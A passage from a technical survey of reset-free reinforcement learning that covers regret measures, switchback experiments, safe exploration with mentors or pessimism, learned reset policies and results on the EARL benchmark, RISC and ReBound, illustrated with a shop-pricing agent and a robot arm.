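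Lifetime reward also reflects damage that a test from a fresh start can miss. In *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning*, Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel (2019) scored agents by their average reward per step over a whole life without resets. One of their simulated robots had to hop at a target speed that changed without warning. A standard learner lunged to match a new speed, fell over and struggled to get up, so it lost both reward and the chance to learn more.

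### Regret when customers react

A raw score doesn't show how much better the agent could have done. Regret measures that gap, but when the environment reacts to the agent, there is more than one way to define the comparison.

Suppose the shop can either discount or charge full price each day. Discounting earns £200. Full price earns £300 if there has been no discount in the past 30 days, but only £50 if there has, because customers wait for the next sale. The agent discounts every day. From the second day on, switching to full price for one day would have earned £150 less, so by the usual measure its regret is zero on those days. Yet if it had charged full price all year, it would have earned £100 more a day, or £36,500 over the year.

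To write this down, let $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the reward at step $t$, which may depend on every action so far. *Standard regret*, also called external regret, changes one action at a time and leaves the past as it was:

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[r_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a) - r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right]$$

*Policy regret* changes the past as well:

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[r_t(a,\dots,a) - r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right]$$

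Standard regret and policy regret both use expected rewards if the agent acts at random. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposed policy regret because an algorithm can keep its standard regret low while performing terribly. The algorithm can find an action that makes every choice on the next step earn a very low reward, and then repeat it. Standard regret stays low because the alternatives at each step would also have earned very little.

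Policy regret accounts for how earlier actions affect later rewards, but no algorithm can keep it low in every environment. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with a case like Heaven or Hell, where the first action determines all later rewards. Standard regret is zero there because later actions make no difference, but policy regret grows in proportion to time.

They also show that the problem becomes manageable if each action affects rewards for only the next $m$ steps. The learner repeats each action for a batch of more than $m$ steps and learns only from the batch's average reward. Early steps in a batch still show the effects of the previous action, but later ones show what would happen if the learner had always acted this way. An algorithm whose standard regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ then has policy regret that grows as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the policy regret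 is 10,000, compared with a standard regret of 1,000. In the shop, where customers remember discounts for 30 days, each batch must last at least 31 days, so the agent can complete only 11 trials in a year.

Standard regret can also keep growing while policy regret stays at zero. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a game where a player whose last two moves were the same earns 0.5 for repeating that move and 1 for switching, while a player whose last two moves were different earns 0 for any move. A player who always repeats the same move does as well as any fixed choice allows, so its policy regret is zero. But switching at any single round would have earned more, so its standard regret keeps growing. Researchers still use policy regret for opponents who adapt. For example, *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026)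 covers opponents who respond to the learner's last few policies.

### Judging an agent by the situations it reached

Policy regret requires knowing how a different past would have turned out, and a history process gives the agent no way to go back and find out. Elelimy and colleagues therefore use *deviation regret*, which starts from the situations the agent actually reached. A *deviation* φ is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as "always charge full price" or "order twice as much when stock is low". Let $G_t$ be the discounted reward over the $H$ steps starting at step $t$, and let σ be the agent's learning rule. The deviation regret is

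$$\rho_T(\varphi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid \varphi(\sigma), h_{t-1}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid \sigma, h_{t-1}\right]\Big)$$

The first term is what the agent would have earned by applying the deviation from history $h_{t-1}$ onwards, and the second is what it could expect from continuing unchanged. An agent is *hindsight rational* for a chosen set of deviations if, in the long run, it has no positive average regret for not applying any of them.

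The evaluation horizon $H$ can determine whether an agent is judged to have acted well. Suppose the shop has been discounting its prices for months, and we weight all future rewards equally. If the agent switches to full price, it earns £50 a day for 30 days and £300 a day afterwards. If it keeps discounting, it earns £200 a day. Switching earns less over 30 days (£1,500 against £6,000) but more over 90 days (£19,500 against £18,000). Continuing to discount therefore incurs regret only if $H$ is longer than 75 days. Even then, the measure excludes any earnings lost during the months of discounting before the evaluation began.

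Elelimy and colleagues estimate the first term by *importance sampling*, which reweights the agent's own experience. For each stretch of $H$ steps, the weight is

$$W_t = \prod_{i=t}^{t+H-1}\frac{\varphi(\pi_i)(a_i \mid h_{i-1})}{\pi_i(a_i \mid h_{i-1})}$$

which is the probability of the agent's actions under the deviation divided by their probability under its own policy. The average of $W_tG_t$ estimates the deviation's return. Suppose the agent charges full price on a random 10% of days, and the deviation is to do so every day. With a horizon of one day, each full-price day gets a weight of 10 and every other day gets 0. This gives the right answer on average, because the agent sees a tenth as many full-price days as the deviation would produce.

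Elelimy and colleagues prove that the estimate converges if the agent takes every action with probability at least $c$ at every step, but the weights can then be as large as $c^{-H}$, which grows exponentially with the horizon $H$. To find out whether 90 days of full price would pay, an agent that chooses full price with probability 0.1 each day would have to choose it 90 times in a row by chance, and that stretch would get a weight of $10^{90}$. The condition also requires the agent to keep trying every action, including any that could close the shop.

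One objection they anticipate is that the deviation would have led the agent into different situations, so a comparison within the old ones has no natural meaning. They answer that the comparison measures how much the agent would have preferred the deviation in the situations it did meet. They add that in some games between learners, low standard regret also means low policy regret. Another objection is that an agent could lower its regret by going somewhere with nothing left to learn. They suggest slowly lengthening the horizon so that the agent has a reason to leave, and argue that if no deviation would help, the agent is doing the best it can. That is a reasonable way to judge its present behaviour, but it leaves out earlier losses that can't be undone, such as the closure of a shop, which the owner would want counted.

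Elelimy and colleagues concede a third objection, that deviation regret cannot rank two agents. An agent that ruins the shop's reputation and then serves the few remaining customers perfectly could have no regret, while one that builds a thriving business but makes small pricing errors would have some. In their own example, an agent's uninformed first move leads either to easy games of rock-paper-scissors or to hard games of Go. Expected return would mostly reward a lucky first move, while deviation regret would measure how well each agent adapted to the game it got.

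The measure is more useful for diagnosing a single agent. Elelimy and colleagues trained PPO on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, for 50 million steps without resets. All ten agents learned for a while and then failed, and none was still learning after 20 million steps. The falling reward didn't show whether the agents could have avoided failing, so the researchers used earlier saved versions of each agent's network as deviations. The best of these almost always outperformed the failing agent from the same point, so the network could represent a better policy.

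### Testing a system while it runs

A *switchback experiment* compares two policies in a live system by alternating between them, so nothing has to be rerun. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces the method to studies from around 1940 that alternated the diets of dairy cows. Online marketplaces now use it because two pricing schemes running side by side would affect each other's customers. Behdin and colleagues recommend it for checking agents that keep learning while in use, as Lyft did with its matching system.

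The simplest version divides the experiment into blocks, assigns a policy to each block at random, and subtracts one policy's average result from the other's. The aim is to estimate the difference between always using one policy and always using the other over the same period. Hu and Wager stress that the estimate applies only to that period, so a test in December does not establish what would happen in July.

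Effects that carry over from one block to the next can bias the result. Hu and Wager give the example of a ride-hailing company that compares sending the nearest driver with a planned method that keeps drivers where passengers will soon need them. Just after a switch, the nearest-driver method benefits from the good positions the planned method left drivers in, while the planned method starts with badly placed drivers. The experiment therefore understates the benefit of planning. In a simulation from *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025), a treatment's whole effect of 0.2 arrived one period late, and the simplest estimate was too low by about 0.2, which put it near zero.

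In the shop, the bias can make the worse pricing policy look better. If the owner alternates weekly between discounts and full price, customers nearly always remember a recent sale. Full-price weeks then earn about £50 a day and discount weeks £200, so discounting looks £150 a day better. In fact, permanent full price would be £100 a day better.

The usual remedy for carryover is a *burn-in* period, in which the analyst ignores results just after each switch. Hu and Wager show that in a standard switchback with carryover, the error shrinks no faster than $T^{-1/3}$, where $T$ is the length of the experiment. The experiment must therefore run at least 1,000 times as long to cut the error to a tenth. With suitable burn-in periods, the rate is close to $T^{-1/2}$, and the experiment must run a little more than 100 times as long.

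Burn-in works well if effects fade quickly. An owner testing two grips on the robot arm could alternate them every hour and ignore the first few minutes. But the shop would have to ignore the first 30 days after each switch. With 60-day blocks, it would get only six blocks a year, one of them probably distorted by Christmas. It would also lose £4,500 in sales during the burn-in each time it moved from discounts to full price. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) explains that precision depends on the number of assignments, so six would leave a wide margin of error. The paper also proposes a series of experiments to find out how long carryover lasts, which the shop would need to know before choosing its blocks.

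*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists large carryover effects, high switching costs and rapidly changing systems among the cases where switchback experiments may be unsuitable. Hu and Wager's guarantees assume that the influence of past actions fades exponentially, which excludes effects that persist or build up. The owner can use a switchback to compare two delivery schedules, but not to test whether a risky supplier would bankrupt the shop, because switching back to the old supplier would not reopen it.

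## Exploring when some mistakes are permanent

The shop's owner still has to decide whether the agent may sign with the risky supplier. The agent can't safely find out by trying, because in problems like Heaven or Hell it learns which action is ruinous only by taking it. The information has to come from outside the agent's own experience. A designer can give the agent prior knowledge of what is safe, a *mentor* (a person or system it can ask for the right action in its present state), or a small number of resets. Each option depends on assumptions that may not hold for the shop.

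### Going only where return is likely

The agent that Moldovan and Abbeel designed relies on prior knowledge. It starts with a belief $b$, which gives a probability to every MDP it might be in, and it explores only where it can probably get back. Suppose someone may recall the agent to its home state $s_0$ at a random time $T$. An exploring policy $\pi_o$ is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

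$$\mathbb{E}_{b}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_o}\left[\Pr(\text{reach } s_0 \mid S_T, \pi_r)\right] \ge \delta$$

where $S_T$ is the agent's state at the moment of recall. With δ at 0.98, a robot helicopter that is learning to fly has a 98% chance of landing safely whenever its owner ends the session.

A single return policy has to work in every MDP the agent considers possible. Suppose the arm can push its mug behind a box, and there are two routes back, one safe and one that ends at the edge of the table. The push is not safe, because the agent doesn't know which route is the safe one. Averaging the possible MDPs into one would hide danger. If the gripper either always lifts a certain mug or never does, with equal probability, then in the average model each attempt succeeds with probability 50%, and the gripper eventually lifts the mug if it keeps trying, whereas in reality there is a 50% chance that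 it never will.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that can be checked efficiently. The condition subtracts a penalty for every move whose result is uncertain. The agent first finds the best return policy under these penalties, then the most informative exploration policy that meets the condition. In one grid-world test, the stricter condition overestimated the risk of getting stuck by a factor of two.

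They also simulated a rover on a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, using real height data. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb only 5, so it could enter a crater and never get out. The table shows how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed in 15,000 steps, measured as a fall in entropy:

| Safety level δ | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
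| 0 (no safety condition) | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

The rover with no safety condition learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Caution therefore helped exploration here, but too much caution, with δ at 1, would have made exploration impossible.

The safety level limits the risk of each plan, but not the total risk over the agent's lifetime. The algorithm makes a new plan after every step and treats the current state as the new home, so small risks can add up. An agent that takes fifty independent 2% risks has a 36% chance of surviving them all. The guarantee also depends on how accurate the agent's belief is. If the shop's agent is confident that suppliers never cheat, any contract will look safe to sign.

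An agent that is able to return can still do damage on the way. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore requires the agent to stay safe as well as be able to return, and predicts the safety of unvisited places from nearby measurements. On a smaller Martian site, its method explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that ignored the need to return soon reached a spot with no safe way onward.

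Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, criticises such methods as overly conservative and argues that requiring detailed knowledge of every possible environment defeats the purpose of learning. The first criticism is a little unfair to Moldovan and Abbeel, since a designer can make their method less cautious by lowering δ. Dai's stronger objection is that some irreversible changes are harmless, such as mixing cream into coffee, so the test should be whether the agent can still earn as much reward afterwards, not whether it can return to the same state.

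### Delegating to an advisor

An agent without this knowledge may be able to get it from an advisor. In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can hand any decision to the advisor, who then acts on its behalf. The advisor has to be *sane*, meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the best long-run reward still available, and that in every state it has more than some fixed chance of taking the best long-run action. An advisor who takes the best action one time in fifteen and otherwise wastes time harmlessly is good enough.

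The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's habits. It draws one according to their current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps before drawing again. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis not yet discarded. If so, the action must be safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise the agent delegates, watches what the advisor does, and updates its probabilities. The agent can end up performing much better than its advisor, because once it knows an action is safe and best, it can take that action every time.

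If the discount factor is γ, the agent effectively plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Ignoring constants, Kosoy's limit on regret grows as the 3/4 power of this horizon, and the limit on delegations grows as the 1/4 power. For a horizon of 10,000 steps, that is 1,000 points of regret and 10 delegations. But both limits also grow as the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, this factor is 1,000, so the limit on regret exceeds the most the agent could lose until the horizon reaches about a trillion steps. The proof also assumes that the number of states is finite and that one of the agent's hypotheses is true.

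Cohen and colleagues drop the finite-state requirement with an agent called Mentee, which defers to its mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring, but this result doesn't establish how long that takes.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues proved a guarantee for a single finite run without resets, in an environment that can have traps and infinitely many states. Before each action, the agent may ask a mentor what the mentor would do. Its regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, minus what the agent earns. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal. The agent never uses the rewards, so everything it learns comes from the mentor's answers.

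Since the agent may never see the same state twice, it has to apply old answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that makes this possible *local generalization*. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^m$ be the mentor's policy. Then for some constant $L$,

$$\left|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

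An action the mentor advised in state $s'$ therefore adds little risk in a nearby state $s$. If the owner approves a £40 refund, approving a £41 refund is probably safe too. The assumption can fail if the state leaves out a sharp boundary, such as a legal threshold at £40.50.

The proof links a series of learning problems, each harder than the one before. It starts with a learner that predicts the mentor's action and is then told the correct action every time. This learner makes very few mistakes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known and fairly simple class. In the first reduction, the learner asks the mentor only about $k$ times in $T$ steps, at random. Each mistake now goes uncorrected for about $T/k$ steps on average, so the learner makes roughly $T/k$ mistakes in total.

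*The second reduction* makes these mistakes less dangerous. Before following its prediction, the agent looks for an earlier state, within ε of the current one, in which the mentor took the predicted action. If it finds none, it asks for help. Even a wrongly predicted action is then one the mentor took in a similar state, so it adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk of catastrophe. Over the whole run, the added risk is about $L\varepsilon T/k$.

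*The third reduction* turns a safety guarantee into a reward guarantee without changing the algorithm. The proof treats any difference between where the agent's action leads and where the mentor's would have led as a possible catastrophe. A catastrophe can make the agent lose at most a full run's reward, which is $T$ points, so the regret is at most about $T$ times the added risk.

Let $n$ be the number of dimensions in the state, meaning how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Plaut and colleagues set $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is then

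$$T \cdot \varepsilon \cdot \frac{T}{k} \;=\; T \cdot T^{-2/(2n+2)} \cdot T^{1/(2n+2)} \;=\; T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

The number of requests grows at the same rate. Most of them are the $k$ random questions, and covering the space of situations closely enough adds a smaller number, about $\varepsilon^{-n}$. Since the exponent is below 1, the average regret per step and the fraction of steps with a request both shrink as the run gets longer. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an environment with traps and infinitely many states.

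The exponent is only just below 1, however, unless the state is very simple:

| Dimensions $n$ | Exponent | Regret, and requests, in 10,000 steps | Steps until the average regret is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 2,200 | 1 million |
| 5 | 11/12 | 4,600 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 21/22 | 6,600 | 10²² |

These figures ignore constants, so they show how the guarantee scales, not how a particular agent will perform. If only the mug's position on the table mattered, the state would have two dimensions. An arm taking ten steps a second would then reach an average regret of 0.1 in a little over a day, after asking for help about 100,000 times. With ten dimensions, it would never reach that level.

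Traps may not be the main reason for the slow rate. Plaut and colleagues point out that a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent, although it covers only environments where the agent can recover from every mistake. The number of questions needed to cover a space of situations grows exponentially with its dimension whether or not mistakes are permanent. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with a log of past decisions, which could greatly reduce the number of questions. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it requires a lot of computation.

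### A pessimist that respects precedent

The agent in Plaut's theorem needs a measure of how far a new situation is from the old ones. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) avoids the need for this measure by having the agent plan for the worst case. The agent ranks the possible environments by how probable it considers them, then selects them from the most probable down until their total probability reaches β, for example 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments.

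The pessimistic agent can also defer to a mentor. At each step, it samples one possible environment and one possible model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do. The agent defers if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by at least a random margin, or if every option has a worst-case value of zero. In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of deferring falls to zero.

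The main safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as the shop's first exclusive contract. Imagine a copy of the true environment that behaves identically until the event occurs and then gives no reward forever. Until the event occurs, no observation can distinguish the copy from the original, so their relative probabilities never change. If β is high enough, the copy is always among the environments the agent plans for. Causing the event is then worth nothing in the worst case, so the agent does something else or defers. The probability that it never causes the event for the first time is at least

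$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

where $w$ is the probability the agent first gives to the true environment, and $c$ is the copy's initial probability divided by $w$. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even think of it. But β may have to be extremely high. If $w$ is 0.1 and $c$ is 0.01, a β of 0.99 guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999. Letting the mentor take all the decisions for a while at the start would help, because it would raise the probability of the true environment.

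One objection is that an agent this cautious will never learn anything, like the arm that keeps putting its mug beside the coaster for fear of Hell. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call such beliefs a *dogmatic prior*. Suppose the arm's habit earns an average of 0.15 out of 1, and it starts out 91% sure that any deviation leads to Hell. Deviating is then worth at most 0.09, which is less than 0.15, so the arm keeps its habit, never sees evidence against its fear, and stays 91% sure forever. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), extra exploration such as Thompson sampling can reduce the problem. But Thompson sampling is also one of the methods that eventually lead an agent into traps.

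The pessimist's safety and the dogmatist's paralysis both come from an imagined Hell that the agent never tests. But the pessimist has a mentor who can test it. If the mentor tries something new and no disaster follows, the agent can rule out the environments where that action would have led to disaster. Cohen and Hutter conclude that pessimism is "not crippling", and prove that the agent can outperform its mentor in a simple case where the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

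That answers the objection only in part, because the mentor in this example already uses both actions. When β is high enough, the agent will probably never take an action its mentor would never take. If the owner would never sell abroad, the agent won't find out that foreign customers pay double. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit any pattern that is 99% likely to be real, and that people miss many of these. This is plausible, but they have no theorem for it. They also have no practical algorithm, except when the set of possible environments is very simple.

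### Paying for resets

When a few resets are acceptable, a designer can allow them and count them against the agent. Dai adds a reset to the agent's list of actions. This action always returns the agent to the initial state and gives no reward, and the agent has to learn when it is stuck and should use it. Dai scores the agent on its regret and on the number of resets it uses. For the comparison to make sense, the best policy must not need resets, so Dai assumes that having them available doesn't raise the best long-run average reward from the initial state. Without this assumption, an agent might do best by repeatedly wrecking its surroundings and resetting.

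Nguyen and Cheng (2023), in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, prove limits on both costs. They divide the agent's life into $K$ blocks of $H$ steps. Each block begins where the last one ended, unless the agent entered a state that needed outside help. They describe learning as a game between two players, where one improves the policy and the other sets a price on resets. If both players learn well, regret and resets both grow more slowly than the number of blocks. For environments that are linear in $d$ known features, both are at most about

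$$\sqrt{d^3H^4K},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of resets per block therefore halves each time the number of blocks quadruples. However, no block can contain more than one reset anyway. With ten features and blocks of ten steps, the formula gives a limit below one reset per block only after 10 million blocks. At ten steps a second, that takes a robot 116 days.

Nguyen and Cheng assume that some policy can avoid resets from every state in which a block begins, not just from the initial state. They describe an environment where the agent could have avoided resets entirely, but its first mistake leads to a reset into a state where every action requires another reset. An owner who refills the shop's bank account without repairing its reputation could create the same situation, because the shop would run out of money again and the owner would have to keep paying.

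### Whether the shop could use a mentor

The owner is the natural mentor for the shop's agent. Cohen and colleagues also suggest using an existing program that people already trust, even if it isn't very good. The shop's old pricing software, for example, could advise on discounts but not on contracts. If the agent describes each day with ten numbers, such as cash, stock and prices, Plaut's formula gives about 280 requests for help in a year of 365 decisions, so the owner would still be running the shop on about three days out of four.

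Recognising a new situation is harder. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state and measures distances perfectly, and acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem. If the shop's agent has no record of the exclusive contract it signed in February, the new supplier's offer in November looks just like offers the owner has approved, so the agent accepts without asking.

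The effect of bad advice depends on the method. Plaut's theorem measures regret relative to the mentor, so an agent that follows the owner into bankruptcy has no regret. Kosoy's agent treats anything its advisor might do as safe, so an advisor who sometimes signs ruinous contracts would teach it to sign them too. The guarantee for Cohen and Hutter's agent against a particular disaster lapses once the mentor has caused it. Cohen and Hutter expect a good mentor to avoid many disasters without recognising them, because causing them would take a long and unusual series of actions. That makes it safer to ask the owner what they would do than to ask whether a plan is safe.

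All of these methods also assume that the mentor answers before the next step. If the supplier's offer expires at noon and the owner is on a flight until three, the agent has to decide without an answer, even if it decides to let the offer lapse. Waiting is safe only if somebody has checked beforehand that it is, so even an agent with a mentor needs some prior knowledge. The owner could supply it by dividing up the decisions in advance. The agent could set prices within fixed limits alone, because a bad price costs a few weeks' profit at most. It would need approval for any contract or any order above a certain share of the shop's cash, and would decline if no approval came in time. The agent would then ask only a handful of questions a month, but it would miss some good offers, and the owner would have to know which decisions need approval.

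## Returning to useful states without a reset

Dividing up the decisions can protect the shop from permanent harm, but a learner can stop improving even when nothing is permanently wrong. A robot arm that practises alone overnight may learn very little, even on a table with a rim, where it can undo any mistake.

### How learning stalls when nothing is broken

Suppose a robot arm learning to lift a mug sometimes succeeds when the mug starts in the middle of the table. One attempt pushes the mug into a corner, where the gripper has never managed to lift it. Later attempts start there and earn no reward, so the learning algorithm has no signal to distinguish better attempts from worse ones, and the mug can stay in the corner for thousands of steps. A reset would have returned it to the middle of the table.

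Sharma and colleagues saw this drift when they mapped where simulated robots spent their time. Robots that were reset frequently stayed near their starting positions and goals. When resets were very rare, a gripper meant to move a mug drifted towards the corners of the table, and a walking robot could leave the area around its goals completely.

Success can also stall learning. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to catch a ball in a cup. A learner without resets caught the ball once and then kept it in the cup to collect reward. It therefore never practised catching again, and it failed when a test started with the ball below the cup.

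Some tasks don't have this problem. Sharma and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah to run and a simulated fish to swim to a target, with gaps of 1,000 to 200,000 steps between resets. Both did worse with longer gaps. The cheetah did worse because each of its value estimates depended on the estimate for the next step, in a chain up to 200,000 steps long. Cutting the chain every 1,000 steps largely fixed this, but it didn't help the fish. The cheetah can keep improving its stride on an endless plain, while the fish has to leave its target before it can practise reaching it again.

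### A second policy that undoes the first

Eysenbach and colleagues train two policies that take turns. The *forward policy* attempts the task, and the *reset policy* then tries to restore the starting state. The reset policy earns a high reward in states that resemble the usual start. For example, the forward policy puts the mug on the coaster, and the reset policy moves it back to the middle of the table. Both learn from the same store of past experience, so each can learn from the other's attempts.

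The reset policy also provides a safety check. It learns a Q-function, $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, which estimates its return if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this is roughly the probability of getting back. The forward policy may take an action only if

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}.$$

Otherwise the robot makes an *early abort*, skipping the action and handing control to the reset policy. With $Q_{\min}$ at 0.4, an arm on an open table would not push the mug towards the edge if it estimated only a 20% chance of getting it back. As the reset policy improves, the arm can use more of the table.

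If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, a person resets the scene. In a small grid world, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 cut these manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. On a simulated pushing task, the method eventually matched ordinary training with half as many manual resets. With a simulated cheetah that could run off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training. It also ended with a higher reward because the cheetah spent less time stuck after a fall.

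Early aborts resemble Moldovan and Abbeel's rule of going only where return is likely, but here the robot learns its chance of return from experience. Its estimates are poor in places it hasn't visited, so it may lose a few mugs before it recognises the danger. Eysenbach and colleagues reduce this problem by training several Q-functions. A cautious robot aborts if any of their estimates falls below the threshold, while a bold one aborts only if all of them do. They expected caution to reduce manual resets but make exploration harder.

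### Choosing where the next attempt starts

If the reset policy always returns the mug to the same spot, the forward policy practises only from that spot. Later methods send the robot to other places between attempts.

R3L, from 2020, uses a second policy that moves the robot toward states it has rarely seen. This gives the robot varied practice, but many of these states may be too hard for it to learn from.

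*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (2021) introduced VaPRL, which chooses starting states to suit the robot's current ability. The arm might first practise with the mug beside the coaster, then a few centimetres away, and so on until it can manage the usual start. VaPRL picks these states from human demonstrations and needs a reward function that can check whether the robot has reached each one.

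MEDAL, from 2022, also uses demonstrations, but its second policy learns to visit the whole range of states in them. If a person has shown the arm how to carry the mug to the coaster, the second policy brings the mug back to various points along the demonstrated routes. According to lecture slides from Stanford (2025), this stops the robot from drifting away and gives the forward policy both easy and hard starts.

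A robot can also avoid separate resets by learning several tasks that set each other up. Abhishek Gupta and others developed this approach in 2021. Moving the mug from the tray to the coaster leaves it ready to be moved back, so all the robot's time goes into learning something useful. But somebody has to find tasks that set each other up, and a failed attempt can leave the mug somewhere that isn't a suitable starting point for any of them.

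### Results on the EARL benchmark

Sharma and colleagues compared several of these methods on EARL, their set of six simulated robot tasks. Robots had to move a mug, close a door, insert a peg, operate kitchen appliances, pick up a light bulb with a four-fingered hand, and walk to marked places in an enclosure. The environment reset only once every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, except for a comparison learner that trained in ordinary episodes. The mug, door and peg tasks gave a reward only for success, so the robots also received a few demonstrations.

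The table shows how well each method's final policy did from a fresh start, averaged over five training runs. The first three tasks have a maximum score of 1. The others have their own scales, on which higher is better.

| Task | Standard method | Forward and reset policies | R3L | VaPRL | Frequent resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Door | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
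| Peg | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Kitchen | −2,705 | −2,733 | −2,639 | not tested | 1,204 |
| Light bulb | −239 | −242 | 729 | not tested | 2,029 |
| Walking | −1,041 | −986 | −186 | not tested | −42 |

Learned resets worked well for the mug and the door, which are fairly easy to put back. None of the methods made real progress on the peg or kitchen tasks, although a learner with frequent resets could do both.

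On the mug task, practice with rare resets gave better results and more robust policies than practice with frequent ones. When Sharma and colleagues started the task from positions spread evenly over the full range, performance fell by 2% for VaPRL and 14.3% for the forward-and-reset method, but by 37.4% for the learner with frequent resets. That learner had practised mostly from tidy starting positions, while the others had learned to continue from wherever their last attempt ended.

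### When to switch policies

Most of these methods switch between policies when the robot reaches its goal or a fixed time runs out. *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* (Patil, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) argues that this wastes time in places where the robot already knows what to do. Its method, RISC, can also switch when the robot is confident it would succeed.

RISC estimates the number of steps $n$ the robot needs to reach its current goal, and turns this into a competence score $F = \gamma^n$. After $k$ steps of the current attempt, it switches with probability

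$$F\,(1-\beta^k),$$

where β controls how long it tends to wait. With γ at 0.99 and β at 0.9, an arm that is 20 steps from its goal and has already been trying for 10 steps has a 53% chance of switching. RISC also sets a minimum length for each attempt and can leave some attempts out of this rule. Otherwise, a robot that was fairly competent in both directions might keep turning round in the same small area.

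On four EARL tasks, RISC had the best overall score of the methods that work without frequent resets. It matched or beat the learner with frequent resets on the door task and on the peg task, where the methods in the table scored at most 0.02. Patil and colleagues warn that RISC may not suit irreversible environments because it explores more aggressively.

RISC gained more from how it updates values when it switches between its forward and reset policies than from when it switches. It treats a switch like a time limit rather than a real ending, so it keeps the estimated value of what would have come next. Without that value, the forward policy's estimates would depend on when and where the reset policy handed over control.

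### Counting the cost of recovery

Keeping all the future value is a mistake if recovery takes time. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) found this in *ReBound* when they trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast around a track. After each crash, a fixed controller backed the car away from the wall at up to one metre per second, and then the learned policy took over again.

Most methods treat the crash as the end of the episode and give everything after it a value of zero. The car therefore learns as though it could never drive again, even if it is back on the track two seconds later. Honda and colleagues call this the *hidden collision penalty*, because it comes on top of any penalty in the reward function. The faster the car recovers, the more these methods overstate the harm of a crash. RISC's update understates it, because it treats recovery as instantaneous.

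ReBound counts the actual time. It treats the action that caused the crash and the whole recovery as one long step, and trains the Q-function towards

$$y = r + \gamma^{L}\max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad L = 1 + \text{recovery steps},$$

where $r$ is the reward for that action, including the crash penalty, and $s'$ is the state after recovery. On one simulated track, recovery took 38 steps on average. With γ at 0.99, the car keeps about 68% of the value it would have had after an instant recovery, so it loses about a third.

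Each test on that track ended at the first crash or after 500 steps. The car crashed in 70% of runs if training had treated a crash as the end of an episode, in all runs if it had treated recovery as instant, and in 3% with ReBound. The instant-recovery policy drove too aggressively because crashes set it back so little. These results are compatible with RISC's on EARL, because switching between policies there is a normal part of practice and not the result of an accident.

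On a real track, the ReBound car averaged 2.00 metres per second, while the car that treated each crash as the end of an episode averaged 1.36. People intervened only to put the car on the track and change its batteries. However, Honda and colleagues trained each method only once on this track, and ReBound's scores varied widely between starting points. To learn stably, ReBound also needed a second adjustment, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward. With a different base algorithm, ReBound improved results on two simulated tracks and worsened them on a third. It assumes the car can recover from every crash.

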